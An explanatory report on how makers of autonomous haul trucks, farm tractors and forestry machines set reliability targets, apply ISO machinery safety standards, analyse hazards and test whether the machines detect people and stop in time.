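# How Manufacturers Decide That an Autonomous Machine Is Safe Enough to Ship

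## The machines, the parties and the decision

Autonomous work machines are vehicles that haul ore, till fields or carry logs with nobody in the cab. The NSW Resources Regulator, in *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in the Australian state of New South Wales, takes its definition from ISO 17757, the international safety standard for such machines. In autonomous mode, a machine performs all the safety-critical and working functions of its job without an operator stepping in. (A person may still give it a destination.)

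The larger of these machines can easily kill a person, and no amount of engineering can reduce that risk to zero. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer (the company that designs and supplies the machine or the system that drives it) therefore has to decide that the remaining risk is low enough. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu (2026) says its own system was the first on the mining market, in 2008, so the industry has had nearly two decades to work out how to make this decision. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a broadly similar decision whenever they release a model.

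### Six kinds of machine

Surface haul trucks carry ore or waste rock from the digging face to a crusher or dump, over the mine's own roads. They are by far the most common autonomous machines in mining. Surface mines around the world had 5,684 autonomous haul trucks in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). The trade journal Mining Technology, using the same firm's data, reported 2,080 in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later, and forecast close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The fleet passed that number more than four years early, and China accounted for about 95% of the growth in the year to July 2026.

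The count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment on board but may still have a driver, so the number running driverless on a given day is lower by an unknown amount. Some manufacturers' figures count trucks shipped or commissioned, which are not necessarily still at work. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck of the largest class in April 2026, and CiDi, a Chinese supplier, says it has shipped 1,900 in total, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). Caterpillar had 690 in operation at the end of 2024, up from 100 in 2017, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025).

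Because of the shift towards China, published safety guidance may describe the older fleets better than the newer and larger ones. GlobalData now ranks the Chinese makers Tonly and LGMG first and second, ahead of Komatsu and Caterpillar. Komatsu and Caterpillar both helped prepare *System Safety for Autonomous Mining*, a 2021 white paper from the Global Mining Guidelines Group, a network of mining companies, equipment makers, researchers and regulators. Tonly and LGMG are not on its list of contributors.

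The main autonomous machine underground is the loader, which miners call an LHD, for load-haul-dump. It scoops up broken rock, carries it along a tunnel and tips it out. The *Global Underground Mining Tele-remote and Autonomous Equipment Development Analysis Report 2025* (2025) puts the world's stock of tele-remote and autonomous-ready underground loaders and trucks at 1,243. A person drives the tele-remote machines from a distance using cameras. Byrnecut, a mining contractor, told the manufacturer Sandvik (2026) that most of its loaders worldwide now run on Sandvik's automation system.

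Drill rigs bore the holes that miners fill with explosives. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 426 autonomous rigs at surface mines in June 2026, 166 of them in Australia. The manufacturer Epiroc reports far more drills in its *Annual and Sustainability Report 2025*, with over 1,200 automated ones, as well as more than 1,250 autonomous loading, hauling and utility machines and over 1,450 tele-remote machines. The gap probably comes from the counting rules, since Epiroc includes every machine it has supplied with software, whoever built it, and doesn't separate surface from underground machines. Autonomy in these machines often covers only one task. Epiroc notes, for example, that some of its autonomous drills still need an operator to move them between areas.

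Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, reports that autonomous, autonomous-ready and tele-remote machines made up an estimated 4.2% of the world's mining trucks, loaders and surface drills in November 2025, up from under 1% in 2020. Almost 300 mines had at least some of these machines, but ten mines held 30% of them.

Those statistics leave out dozers, the tracked machines that push earth and rock with a blade. Their level of autonomy is harder to determine. Some have worked semi-autonomously since at least 2019, and Mining Technology describes driverless dozers as rapidly joining the trucks. But Caterpillar's *Cat MineStar Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* describes the company's offering for dozers as remote operation, with a person still in control.

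Autonomous farm tractors reached the market later and for a narrower job. After five years of work with test customers, John Deere (2025) released an upgrade kit in February 2025 that lets certain large tractors till a field with nobody on board. The additions John Deere (2026) announced the following January were more tillage tools. A company manager explained in AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) that the farmer pulls into a field he has already mapped, sets the tillage, adjusts the tool and leaves.

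The forwarder, which collects cut logs in the forest and carries them out, is still a research machine in its autonomous form. According to Luleå University of Technology's *Autonomous forwarder impresses at international forestry fair* (2024), the Swedish prototype follows a planned route, mainly by GPS, and uses sensors to find logs. It picks the nearest log, moves within reach, switches to crane control for loading, and starts again. Forest Machine Magazine's *Autonomous Forwarder Project* dates the first demonstration to October 2021 and the first real trials to February 2024. Scientific American suggests that use may stay within Sweden for now, because commercial forestry there has well-identified paths and good satellite data on logged areas, while many American loggers work in natural stands.

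### One truck and one person

The vocabulary of machine safety is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a driverless haul truck is coming down a ramp with 290 tonnes of ore, the payload of Komatsu's most widely deployed model. Round the bend, a mechanic has stepped out of a pickup to look at a broken pump.

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, here the moving truck with a person in its path. The *harm* is the injury or death that could follow. The NSW Resources Regulator tells mines to assume one death as the maximum reasonable consequence when such a machine encounters a person, and possibly several when it encounters a group. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The severity can hardly be reduced with a truck this size, so nearly all the work of reducing risk goes into making the encounter less likely or making the truck stop in time.

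Stopping in time is a *safety function*, a machine function whose failure would raise the risk of harm. According to ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar Minestar Command Enables Autonomous Hauling*, Caterpillar's trucks slow down or stop automatically when they detect an obstacle or anticipate an encounter with another vehicle. For a truck to stop before it hits the mechanic, its perception system (the sensors and software that detect, locate and recognise things around the truck) has to detect him, its control system has to command the brakes, and the brakes have to stop the truck within the distance left. If any of these steps fails, the whole safety function fails. Engineers use a scale of performance levels, from a to e (the strictest), to specify how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously.

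If all goes well, the truck ends up in a *safe state*, a condition in which it no longer endangers anyone. For a haul truck, that usually means standing still with the brakes on. It has to stay that way because people walk up to stopped machines to find faults and repair them. Mines in New South Wales must report both unintended movement and failures to stop to the regulator.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the protective measures are in place. For example, dust may hide a mechanic from the sensors, or he may have entered by a track that nobody thought to close. A *release decision* is the choice to let a machine be used outside its developer's own tests, and it depends on how much residual risk there is.

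Removing the driver from a mining machine protects the driver but exposes other workers to a different risk, because people still work in the autonomous operating zone, the designated area where machines may run driverless. The regulator's guideline mentions inspections, repairs, road maintenance and the change of operators on manually driven machines.

### Who decides, and about what

Mining guidance differs on what "safe enough" means. The Global Mining Guidelines Group considers a system safe once its risks are down to an acceptable level, such as "as low as reasonably practicable", and adds that a change to autonomy should improve the safety of the system overall. The NSW Resources Regulator rules out any resulting increase in the risk to workers, whatever the reason for introducing the machines. If fifty drivers leave the pit and three mechanics face slightly more danger than before,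 overall safety has very likely improved, but on a strict reading the mine has failed the regulator's test because the risk to those three has risen.

Nobody can settle such a question for all mines at once, which is one reason the decision is made at least twice. The manufacturer releases a product for a stated use. Later the operator, meaning the mine, farm or forestry business that uses the machine, accepts it for a particular site.

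The manufacturer knows how the truck's control system is built and how it behaved in tests, but has never seen most of the roads the truck will drive on. The operator knows those roads and the habits of the people who use them, but has little ability to inspect the software. The NSW Resources Regulator therefore expects mine operators to review, among other things, how the expected weather and ground conditions affect the machine's performance, the layout of the mine's roads and intersections, and where the machines could encounter pedestrians and other vehicles.

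A manufacturer's safety claim to an operator always depends on conditions, which cover matters such as speed, road layout and staff training. The Global Mining Guidelines Group wants those conditions accepted by people who can confirm that the site meets them. It also warns operators against relying on a standard before they have checked that they are using the equipment as intended.

Machine learning makes the split less clear. The white paper's example is obstacle avoidance, which is a core function of the product and so the manufacturer's responsibility. But it has to be adapted to the kinds of object found at a specific site and where they appear. A system that has learned to recognise pickups and people at one mine may need more work before anyone can rely on it at another.

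There can also be more than two decisions. At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, other manufacturers built the trucks for human drivers, and Epiroc supplied the system that now drives them. The first converted trucks ran only in controlled production zones before the mine-wide rollout. Each such expansion is, or should be, a new acceptance decision. The NSW Resources Regulator warns about the temptation to expand the use of autonomous machines without reassessing the risks.

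On a farm, the operator may be a single farmer who is unlikely to have a safety engineer to consult. Under John Deere's scheme, farmers can even install the camera kit themselves. Safety therefore depends much more on the manufacturer's decision and on how clearly the company states its conditions.

The regulator and the insurer also influence the outcome, but they make neither decision. The regulator sets the legal duties and, in New South Wales, must be told of collisions, unintended movements and any loss of control. The insurer decides whether to cover the losses that could still occur, and at what price.

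### An example fleet

Talk of low risk means little without a number of hours to set it against, so it helps to have a fleet to calculate with. The one used from here on is invented. It has 50 haul trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, or a little over two-thirds of all the hours there are:

50 trucks × 6,000 hours = 300,000 truck-hours a year

Real fleets vary widely in size. Caterpillar has worked on a quarry with four autonomous trucks, and the Baishihu coal mine in China has 420. Roy Hill's fleet is the closest of these to the invented one, with 78 converted trucks according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

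Suppose that a dangerous failure happens once in every million truck-hours. The invented mine would see it about once in three years and four months, so a manager could take the job and leave it without ever seeing the failure. A manufacturer with 1,000 trucks running the same hours would see it six times a year, if its customers report what happens. The manufacturer can therefore learn far more about rare failures, but only once it has a large fleet in the field, and it has no such record when it releases its first truck.

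The route to that first release starts with a list of hazards. In the Global Mining Guidelines Group's sequence, the developers identify what could go wrong, including the case of the mechanic on the ramp, and assess the risk of each hazard. They choose controls and turn them into requirements, such as how far away the truck must detect a person, and record which requirement addresses which hazard. They then design and build the system to meet those requirements. During verification and validation, they check that each control works, that the initial assumptions still hold, and that every test traces back to a hazard on the list. For a product sold to many sites, the manufacturer's own release decision naturally comes after these checks. The operator next makes sure the site has trained staff, supporting systems and monitoring tools, and deals with the risks of the start-up period. The evidence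 goes into a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case has to be complete just before the machines enter service, and someone with the authority to refuse signs off on the basis of it.

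## Setting a reliability target for each safety function

After listing the hazards, engineers decide how reliable each protection has to be. For each safety function, they set the highest rate at which it may fail dangerously. For the truck on the ramp, the usual target for the stopping function is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

The procedure for setting that number starts with ISO 12100, the general international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machines. The designer first defines the machine's limits: what it is for, where it will run, who may be near it and how people could foreseeably misuse it. For a haul truck, these would include the steepest ramp, the highest speed and whether people on foot may use the same roads. Within those limits, the designer lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each and decides whether to reduce it.

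ISO 12100 also sets the order in which designers must apply remedies. The first step is to remove the hazard through design. Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä (2023), in *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles*, give the example of a clamp that can't crush a finger because its gap is under 5 mm, too small for the finger to fit. Where removing the hazard is impossible, the second step is to add safeguards, such as fences or sensors that stop the machine. The third is to tell users about any remaining risk. Information may not replace the earlier steps, so a manufacturer can't print a warning in the manual instead of fitting sensors. The current edition dates from 2010, and ISO (2026) had a draft of its successor open for comment until 14 September.

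With a haul truck, the first step removes only some of the risk. The manufacturer can cap the truck's speed and the mine can move the pump away from the road, but the mechanic will still depend largely on safeguards. Some safeguards, such as a fence, work whatever the truck's software does. Others, such as stopping for a person, require the control system to work correctly. This part of safety is called *functional safety*, and its functions are the ones that need a reliability target.

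### The risk graph

Engineers can find the target with the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems. The graph is a decision tree with three questions, each with two possible answers.

Severity is serious if the accident could kill someone or injure them irreversibly. Exposure is frequent if people are in danger more than once every 15 minutes, or for more than a twentieth of the operating time. Escape counts as possible only if people have a realistic chance of avoiding the hazard or greatly reducing the harm. That depends, for example, on how suddenly the danger arises and how well trained they are. The answers lead to a required performance level:

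| Severity | Exposure | Escape possible | Escape scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent | b | c |
| Serious | Rare | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent | d | e |

Engineers have to assess the risk as if the safety function did not exist, because counting its protection would lower the reliability required of it. They may assume that fences and gates are already in place. If reliability data and accident history show that the hazardous event is unlikely, they may lower the target by one level.

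The function "stop for an object in the path" can be rated with the mechanic as the object. A truck that hits him will probably kill him, so the severity is serious. People on foot usually come near a truck less than once every 15 minutes, so exposure is rare. He has little chance of escaping a truck that comes round a bend faster than he can run. Together, these ratings give level d. Malm and colleagues reach the same level for detecting a person in a mine, and report that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, also sets it. They warn that other assumptions may give other results.

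Exposure is one such assumption. If a crew works beside the road all day, exposure becomes frequent and the required level rises to e. For a truck that runs 6,000 hours a year, a twentieth of the operating time is 300 hours, or about 50 minutes a day. A manufacturer that designs to level d therefore assumes that people are seldom in the truck's way, and the mine has to make sure this remains true.

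Slowing the truck would lower the required performance level by at most one step, from d to c. A draft of ISO 13849-1 that Malm and colleagues cite lists a speed below 1 metre per second, a slow walk, as one of the conditions for treating escape as possible, and no mine would want to haul ore that slowly.

The graph is coarse, with a lost finger and a crushed pickup carrying four people both classed as serious. It also gives no level for a collision between two driverless trucks in an empty zone, because nobody is there to be hurt. Malm and colleagues point out that such a collision could still start a fire, and that smoke in an underground mine can suffocate people far away.

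### What the levels mean in numbers

Each performance level covers a range of dangerous failure rates. The table below gives each range in failures per million hours, and the number of failures a year that one function at that level would produce in the example fleet, which runs 300,000 truck-hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Safety integrity level | Failures a year in the example fleet |
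|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | none | 3 to 30 |
| b | 3 to 10 | SIL 1 | 0.9 to 3 |
| c | 1 to 3 | SIL 1 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | SIL 2 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | SIL 3 | 0.003 to 0.03 |

Safety integrity levels, or SILs, come from IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems in all industries. IEC 62061 applies them to machinery. Machine builders don't use SIL 4, which is for safety functions whose failure could cause a catastrophe.

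If one safety function on every truck were at the upper limit of level d, the fleet would have 0.3 dangerous failures a year. With ten such functions on each truck, it would have three a year, and the risk graph doesn't account for that total.

Such a failure is not yet an accident. It means that the truck would not stop if someone were in its path, and most of the time nobody is. How often it leads to a collision depends on how long the fault stays hidden and how often people step out. Suppose that someone steps in front of each truck once in 1,000 running hours, and that the truck's self-checks expose a fault within 10 hours. The chance of an encounter in that window is about 1 in 100:

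0.3 failures a year × 0.01 = 0.003 encounters a year, or one in about 330 years

If only a yearly inspection would reveal the fault, the fault would last 3,000 running hours on average. In that time three people would step out, and the truck would probably hit the first. The risk can therefore differ about a hundredfold at the same failure rate, depending on how quickly the machine detects its own faults.

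Before the first release, there is no field record of failures, so engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the design. They need to know how many independent channels perform the function, how long a channel runs on average before it fails dangerously, and what share of dangerous failures the built-in checks detect. One design that Malm and colleagues plot reaches level d with two channels, an average of 10 to 30 years before a dangerous failure in each, and checks that catch 60 to 90% of such failures. A single channel without those checks would reach only level b even at 30 years, or about 263,000 hours, because it would fail dangerously 3.8 times in a million hours. Engineers also have to account for events, such as a power fault, that can disable both channels and so reduce the benefit of having two.

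The weakest part of the chain limits the level of the whole function, so an excellent brake controller cannot make up for a mediocre sensor. Failure rates along the chain also add up, so each part may use only a share of the total allowed. For a communication link, the recommended share is 1%, which at level d means one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

Reliability targets are harder to meet with sensors. In 2023, Malm and colleagues found that long-range outdoor sensors of level d were difficult to get. One workaround is to use a less reliable long-range sensor to slow the machine and a short-range sensor of level d to stop it. But if the truck can stop in time only because it has already slowed down, the slowing arguably needs level d too, as Malm and colleagues acknowledge.

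Software doesn't fit the calculation well, and engineers do not compute a failure probability for it. The standards instead prescribe development methods, with more rigour at higher levels, and treat software written that way as meeting the corresponding failure rate. So a figure like "less than one in a million hours" rests partly on a calculation about hardware and partly on a judgement about how carefully people developed the software.

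### Versions for mines and farms

ISO 13849-1 covers machinery in general. ISO 19014 is the version for earth-moving machines and uses its own machine performance levels, also from a to e. ISO 25119 is the version for tractors and other farm and forestry machines and uses agricultural performance levels.

Both sector standards include controllability in the rating, which is roughly whether a person could still bring the machine under control and prevent the harm. This makes sense for a tractor with a driver, but a driverless truck has nobody in the cab to try. Malm and colleagues conclude that ISO 19014 may be difficult to apply to autonomous machines for this reason. The scope of a draft revision from ISO (2024) also assumes that an operator is present. It excludes minor controls, such as wipers and headlights, whose failure the operator would notice.

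That revision reached its final draft in June, according to ISO (2026). Its main changes include better wording on controllability, so the concept will probably stay. A new fifth part, which ISO (2026) lists with a date of 9 October, contains tables of the required levels for each function and type of machine. These tables should spare manufacturers some argument over individual ratings, at least for functions that conventional machines also have.

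### "Acceptable" risk in ISO 17757

The current edition of ISO 17757, the safety standard for autonomous mining and earth-moving machines, is from 2019. ISO reviewed it in 2024 and left it unchanged, and the catalogue entry shows no revision under way (ISO, 2019).

The first edition (ISO, 2017) requires a documented risk assessment based on the principles of ISO 12100, and every identified risk must be reduced to "acceptable risk levels". Safety-related controls must meet the "appropriate" performance level, and the standard refers readers to ISO 13849, ISO 19014, IEC 62061 or IEC 61508 to choose it. China's counterpart has nearly the same wording, according to an English summary from Code of China, a publisher of translated standards. It allows the manufacturer, the system integrator or the site manager to assess whether a system conforms.

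The 2017 text requires that people be able to stop every machine from a safe distance. If a remote supervisor system controls the machines, its operator must be able to stop all of them at once, and none may move again until a person intervenes. The supplier should also state the longest delay before the brakes engage.

ISO 17757 sets no numerical risk limit for the machine as a whole, such as a maximum number of deaths per million hours. It defines a safe state in terms of an "acceptable level of risk". A single limit would be hard to defend because mines differ so much in traffic and in the number of people on foot. Without one, however, two manufacturers can both follow the standard and sell trucks with quite different levels of risk.

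### When nothing has failed

All of these targets concern failed parts. A truck whose camera, computer and brakes all work can still mistake a crouching mechanic for a rock and keep driving. However often this happens, the calculated failure rate stays the same because no part has failed. Some documented incidents with driverless machines involved no broken part.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) describes existing functional safety standards as "not suited" to design questions about complex new systems such as obstacle detection. But its own scope excludes machine learning and decisions that software derives from sensor data. ISO's 2021 technical report on machine learning and ISO 12100 excludes safety sensors and safety controls that use AI. ISO 17757 does name possible errors, including late detection, wrong location and misclassification.

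ISO is preparing a standard for this gap, ISO 6135, which will address the "safety of the intended functionality" of earth-moving machines, meaning the risk from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. It reached the committee-draft stage in May, according to ISO (2026), so publication is still some way off. According to ISO's summary, the standard will not cover faults that ISO 19014 already covers or machines that continue learning after development.

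Until then, a manufacturer's chance of catching such errors on paper depends a good deal on how its engineers look for hazards. Three methods are common.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers start with the individual parts and ask how each could fail and what would follow, for example if a brake valve sticks. The method is systematic, but the Global Mining Guidelines Group notes that it makes combinations of failures hard to find. FMEA covers a misjudged scene only if someone thinks to treat it as a part failure, even though the part is working normally.

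In *fault tree analysis*, engineers start with an unwanted event, such as "the truck does not stop for the mechanic", and break it down into its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. If the engineers know the failure rates at the bottom of the tree, they can calculate the rate at the top. For example, detection might fail dangerously 0.6 times in a million hours, the control logic 0.2 times and the brake control 0.1 times. Any one of these failures is enough to cause the event, so the rates add up to 0.9 per million hours, just inside level d.

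Fault trees are useful for checking a target, and *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) describes them as mainly a tool for analysing hardware and calculating fault rates. An engineer can add a box for "working camera does not recognise the mechanic", but data on component failures won't provide a number for it. If the engineer leaves the box out, the calculation assumes that this never happens.

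*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, starts with how a system is controlled instead of with its parts. Engineers diagram the commands and feedback between the truck's computer, the brakes and the human supervisor, then identify when giving a command, or failing to give one, would be dangerous. They list "The computer does not command braking while a person is in the path" whatever the cause, and look for causes afterward. An obvious possible cause is that the computer has wrongly classified the road as clear, which can happen even if all its parts work.

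The robotaxi company Waymo uses all three methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) suggests that STPA may be better than traditional methods at spotting dangerous interactions caused by either a failure or a deficiency in the intended function. Waymo still had to develop its own method for analysing the software that decides how its cars behave. The Global Mining Guidelines Group says that STPA takes a long time and does not rate the risks it finds.

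STPA is therefore the most likely of the three to identify the danger to the crouching mechanic. A fault tree can show how much that danger adds to the total, but only once the manufacturer knows how often the truck fails to detect a crouching person. To find out, it has to test the truck with people, or realistic dummies, in its path.

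## Showing that the machine will detect a person and stop

Before engineers test a truck with a dummy in its path, they need to know how far away the truck has to detect it. The answer is the distance the truck travels while it reacts, plus the distance it needs to brake, plus a margin for error. For a truck at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and then slows at a steady rate *a*, the first two add up to:

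d = vt + v²/2a

Suppose, for illustration, that the truck travels at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), reacts in 1 second and brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 11 metres before braking begins and another 31 while braking, so it needs 42 metres to stop.

If a wet road halves the braking, the second term doubles and the total rises to 73 metres. A truck that can reliably detect a person only 42 metres away would then have to slow to about 30 km/h. On a ramp that drops 1 metre in 10, gravity reduces braking by about 1 m/s², as much as the wet road did. If the ramp is also wet, these brakes could do little more than keep the truck from speeding up.

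The bend also limits the truck's speed. If it hides the mechanic until he is 30 metres away, the truck can do at most 33 km/h there, even on dry and level ground, and a better sensor on the truck wouldn't change that. Small farm machines need much less distance to stop. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a 1.9-tonne orchard robot with a top speed of 3 metres per second, which would stop in about 5 metres with the same reaction time and braking.

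The margin depends partly on how well the sensors measure distance. For *Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera* (2025), Rossi, Cioccolo and colleagues ran 128 tests on a farm with a camera that works out distance from the shift between two images. They placed a flat one-square-metre panel 4 to 16 metres from the camera, at noon on a sunny day and around sunset on a cloudy one. After they modelled the camera's systematic errors, a typical error of 0.46 to 0.64 metres remained.

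An error of half a metre is tolerable, but the error in this kind of camera grows with the square of the distance. At 42 metres, the same mismatch between the images produces about seven times the error it does at 16 metres. Objects beyond the camera's working range tend to show up at its maximum reading, usually 64 metres, which could lead a truck's computer to calculate that it has plenty of room.

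### What the standards require

The main standard for autonomous farm machines is ISO 18497. With the 2018 edition, testers used a standard obstacle that represents a seated person (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, 2025). *Test to evaluate agricultural technologies with integrated AI via AgrifoodTEF*, from the French research institute INRAE, shows one made of matt olive green PVC. The colour presumably makes it hard to pick out against a crop.

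In July 2024, ISO replaced that edition with four parts, covering machine design principles, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones, and verification and validation. The obstacle remains, and test centres still use it. But in the fourth part of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the annex material on test objects is only guidance, as are some 25 pages of example test procedures. Other annexes cover the physical properties of people and environmental effects, which a single green obstacle can't represent.

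The second part requires measures against four errors: failing to detect a person or obstacle, detecting it late, misclassifying it and getting its location wrong. ISO lists 18 typical reasons for the first two errors, most of which can occur without a broken part. Crops or dust may hide the person. On rough ground the machine may pitch so that its laser beam points at the sky. A thermal sensor may miss someone who is the same temperature as the surroundings, and a processor busy with another task may respond late.

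ISO adds that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, and that the manufacturer and the operator need to know each technology's limitations. It suggests combining sensors with different strengths. The second part excludes forestry, so the maker of an autonomous forwarder cannot adopt it as is.

ISO 21815 covers collision warning and avoidance for earth-moving machines. Its first part contains the general requirements. Another part defines the messages that a detection device from one supplier can send to make another company's machine slow down or stop. This is useful in a mine with several makes of truck. However, the standard is mainly about systems that assist a driver, and a driverless truck has nobody in the cab to notice that the device has missed someone.

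Neither standard includes a method for systematically finding the situations in which a working system goes wrong. For this, the car industry has ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by a system's limits rather than its faults. Engineers first identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or a person crouching. They test the system under these conditions, then look for triggers they haven't identified, for example by driving in varied conditions.

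Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, explain that machine makers need something similar because a sensor can meet the functional safety standards and still be unsuitable for detecting people. For forest machines, *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) proposes using ISO 21448 together with the machinery standards. ISO 6135, the draft standard for earth-moving machines, should eventually fill the same gap in mining.

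### Trials with dummies and people

Piovaccari and colleagues compare Japanese and French test protocols for farm machines. In the Japanese test, testers place three standard obstacles in front of a driverless tractor and three behind it. The tractor has to detect an obstacle as it approaches, warn people nearby and stop without touching the obstacle. The test does not distinguish between detecting an obstacle and detecting a person.

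The French protocols, known as ARPA, test the detection of obstacles and people separately. This is important because a PVC obstacle shows only that the machine can detect something of that size. A detector that relies on the shape or warmth of a human body might fail on the obstacle and work well on people, or the other way round. For people, testers use a heated child dummy, which they place standing, lying along the machine's direction of travel, and lying across it. The position matters because a machine that reliably stops for a seated shape may still miss a child lying between two rows.

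In *ARPA 4*, from the European test-site network AgrifoodTEF, testers put the dummies in artificial crop rows and track the moving robot with a laser. AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 2* covers rain, fog and night. For the rain and fog tests, the robot stands in a chamber while testers place the standard obstacle at the edge of the robot's hazard zone, and then at the edge of the warning zone farther out. Each series starts with a run without an obstacle, which should expose a sensor that mistakes the weather for an obstacle.

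British researchers have moved on to testing detection with real people. In the University of Lincoln's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), a human observer marks whether the robot responds correctly as conditions change. The robot must first pass a test without people present, and it must pass both tests before the stopping test in *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from ARRNet, a British network on regulating farm robots. This order is sensible because a faulty detector should be found before live volunteers are involved. But the live test uses a straight path of 10 to 20 metres, which is shorter than the 42 metres the truck in the example needs to stop.

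The most thorough of these designs is the outdoor test stand that Meltebrink and colleagues use in Osnabrück, Germany. It carries 15 detection systems from eight manufacturers, including lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, ultrasound and several kinds of camera. A child dummy moves through each system's detection area from different directions at up to 2.3 metres per second. Every six milliseconds, the stand records where the dummy is and whether the system reports it, so the dummy moves at most 1.4 centimetres between records.

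The result is a map of where the system detects the dummy. Engineers lay it over the area the system is supposed to cover, and any gap is a place where a person could stand unnoticed. Tests run every three hours, day and night, all year, and also start automatically when rain or fog comes in. Unlike a climate chamber, the stand is exposed to realistic combinations of weather, but engineers can't choose the combination. The stand was built around an autonomous feed mixer for livestock, so it moves the sensors at no more than 2 metres per second, less than a fifth of the truck's speed.

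### The people who are hardest to detect

Field experience suggests that unusual postures, such as the mechanic's crouch, and partial cover make people at least as hard to detect as bad weather does. Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre, NREC, built a group of autonomous tractors that drove more than 2,400 kilometres in a citrus orchard. NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture* reports that, even with a sophisticated detection system, a key limitation was detecting people who were partly hidden by branches and weeds, lying on the ground or in other unusual positions.

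Detection gets harder with distance. *Enhancing Instance Segmentation in Agriculture* warns that a farm detector may miss people at the far edge of a field who fill less than about 10 by 10 pixels of the image. If only a person's head and shoulders show above a crop, half a metre wide and half a metre high, they would fill 10 by 10 pixels at 32 metres for a camera with images 1,280 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view. The truck would need to have detected that person 10 metres earlier. A camera with more pixels would help but would need more computing. Narrowing the field of view would also help, though the camera would then see less to the sides.

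People who approach from the side are also at risk. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) concerns a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light. The riskiest scenario is a person approaching unnoticed from the side while the robot moves from one row to the next. A test with dummies placed only straight ahead would not reveal this risk.

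In a forest, every trunk hides some of the ground behind it. *FOSCo-Net* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for a robot's path-planning software: treating the hidden ground as free risks a collision, but treating it as blocked often leaves no route through a dense stand. The paper proposes a neural network that predicts what lies behind the trunks. That may be good enough for finding a route, but no such prediction can establish that a forestry worker isn't standing there.

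Sensing through the leaves doesn't solve the problem either. Jain and Kothari (2026), in *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion*, found that their ground-based lidar penetrated vegetation too poorly to be much use for detecting objects. Their detector for thermal images did better, with a mean average precision of about 0.83 on three classes of object. This score, which has a maximum of 1, reflects both how many of the objects a detector finds and how few false detections it makes. Their work was intended for search and rescue, where a second pass over the same area is possible, but a forwarder may have only one chance to detect a person.

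Another way to detect people behind tree trunks is to look from a different position. *Cybersecurity Pathways* describes a project in which a drone looks for people whom the terrain hides from autonomous forwarders. The forwarder's safety then depends partly on the drone and the radio link.

Public data on people near forest machines is still scarce. *Viking Hill Dataset* (2026) provides lidar, radar and camera recordings from a forest with labelled trees, but leaves data on people to future datasets. Tests with sawdust and dirt on the sensors are also still to come.

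At the rate assumed earlier, the example fleet has 300 encounters with people a year, so a detector that misses 1% of people would miss three a year. A level d hardware fault that the truck quickly detects coincides with an encounter only about 0.003 times a year. For misses to be equally rare, they would have to happen in only 1 in 100,000 encounters. A mean average precision of 0.83 can't be converted into such a miss rate, and demonstrating a rate that low would take a very large number of trials, a problem covered in the section on how much testing counts as evidence.

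### Why learned detectors fit functional safety badly

Most software that recognises people now uses machine learning. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a person looks like, and the network's behaviour comes from that training. This works much better than handwritten rules, but it undermines the reasoning behind a performance level.

Two networks trained on similar images may both miss the same crouching mechanic, whereas two brake valves seldom fail in the same hour. Self-checks can detect a dead camera but not a missed person, because the network's output is then the same as on an empty road. The network's time between failures also depends on what happens in front of the truck, so it can change when the truck moves to another mine.

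The software development methods that the standards prescribe don't help much either, because they rely on tracing each requirement through the design and code to a test. Engineers can write the requirement "detect a crouching person" for a trained network, but no line of code implements it. According to the Global Mining Guidelines Group's white paper, only the requirements stage of machine learning compares well with the normal process. *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (de Koning, 2025) lists six areas in which it is difficult for highly automated machines to comply with safety standards, including behaviour derived from data and the limits of formal verification.

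The Global Mining Guidelines Group's category of "non-deterministic" software includes complex processing of sensor data as well as machine learning. The group considers it unlikely that a manufacturer can credit such software with a significant reduction in risk, so other controls have to reduce the risk. These can be conventional software that is independent of the learned part, mechanical devices, or rules about who may enter the zone.

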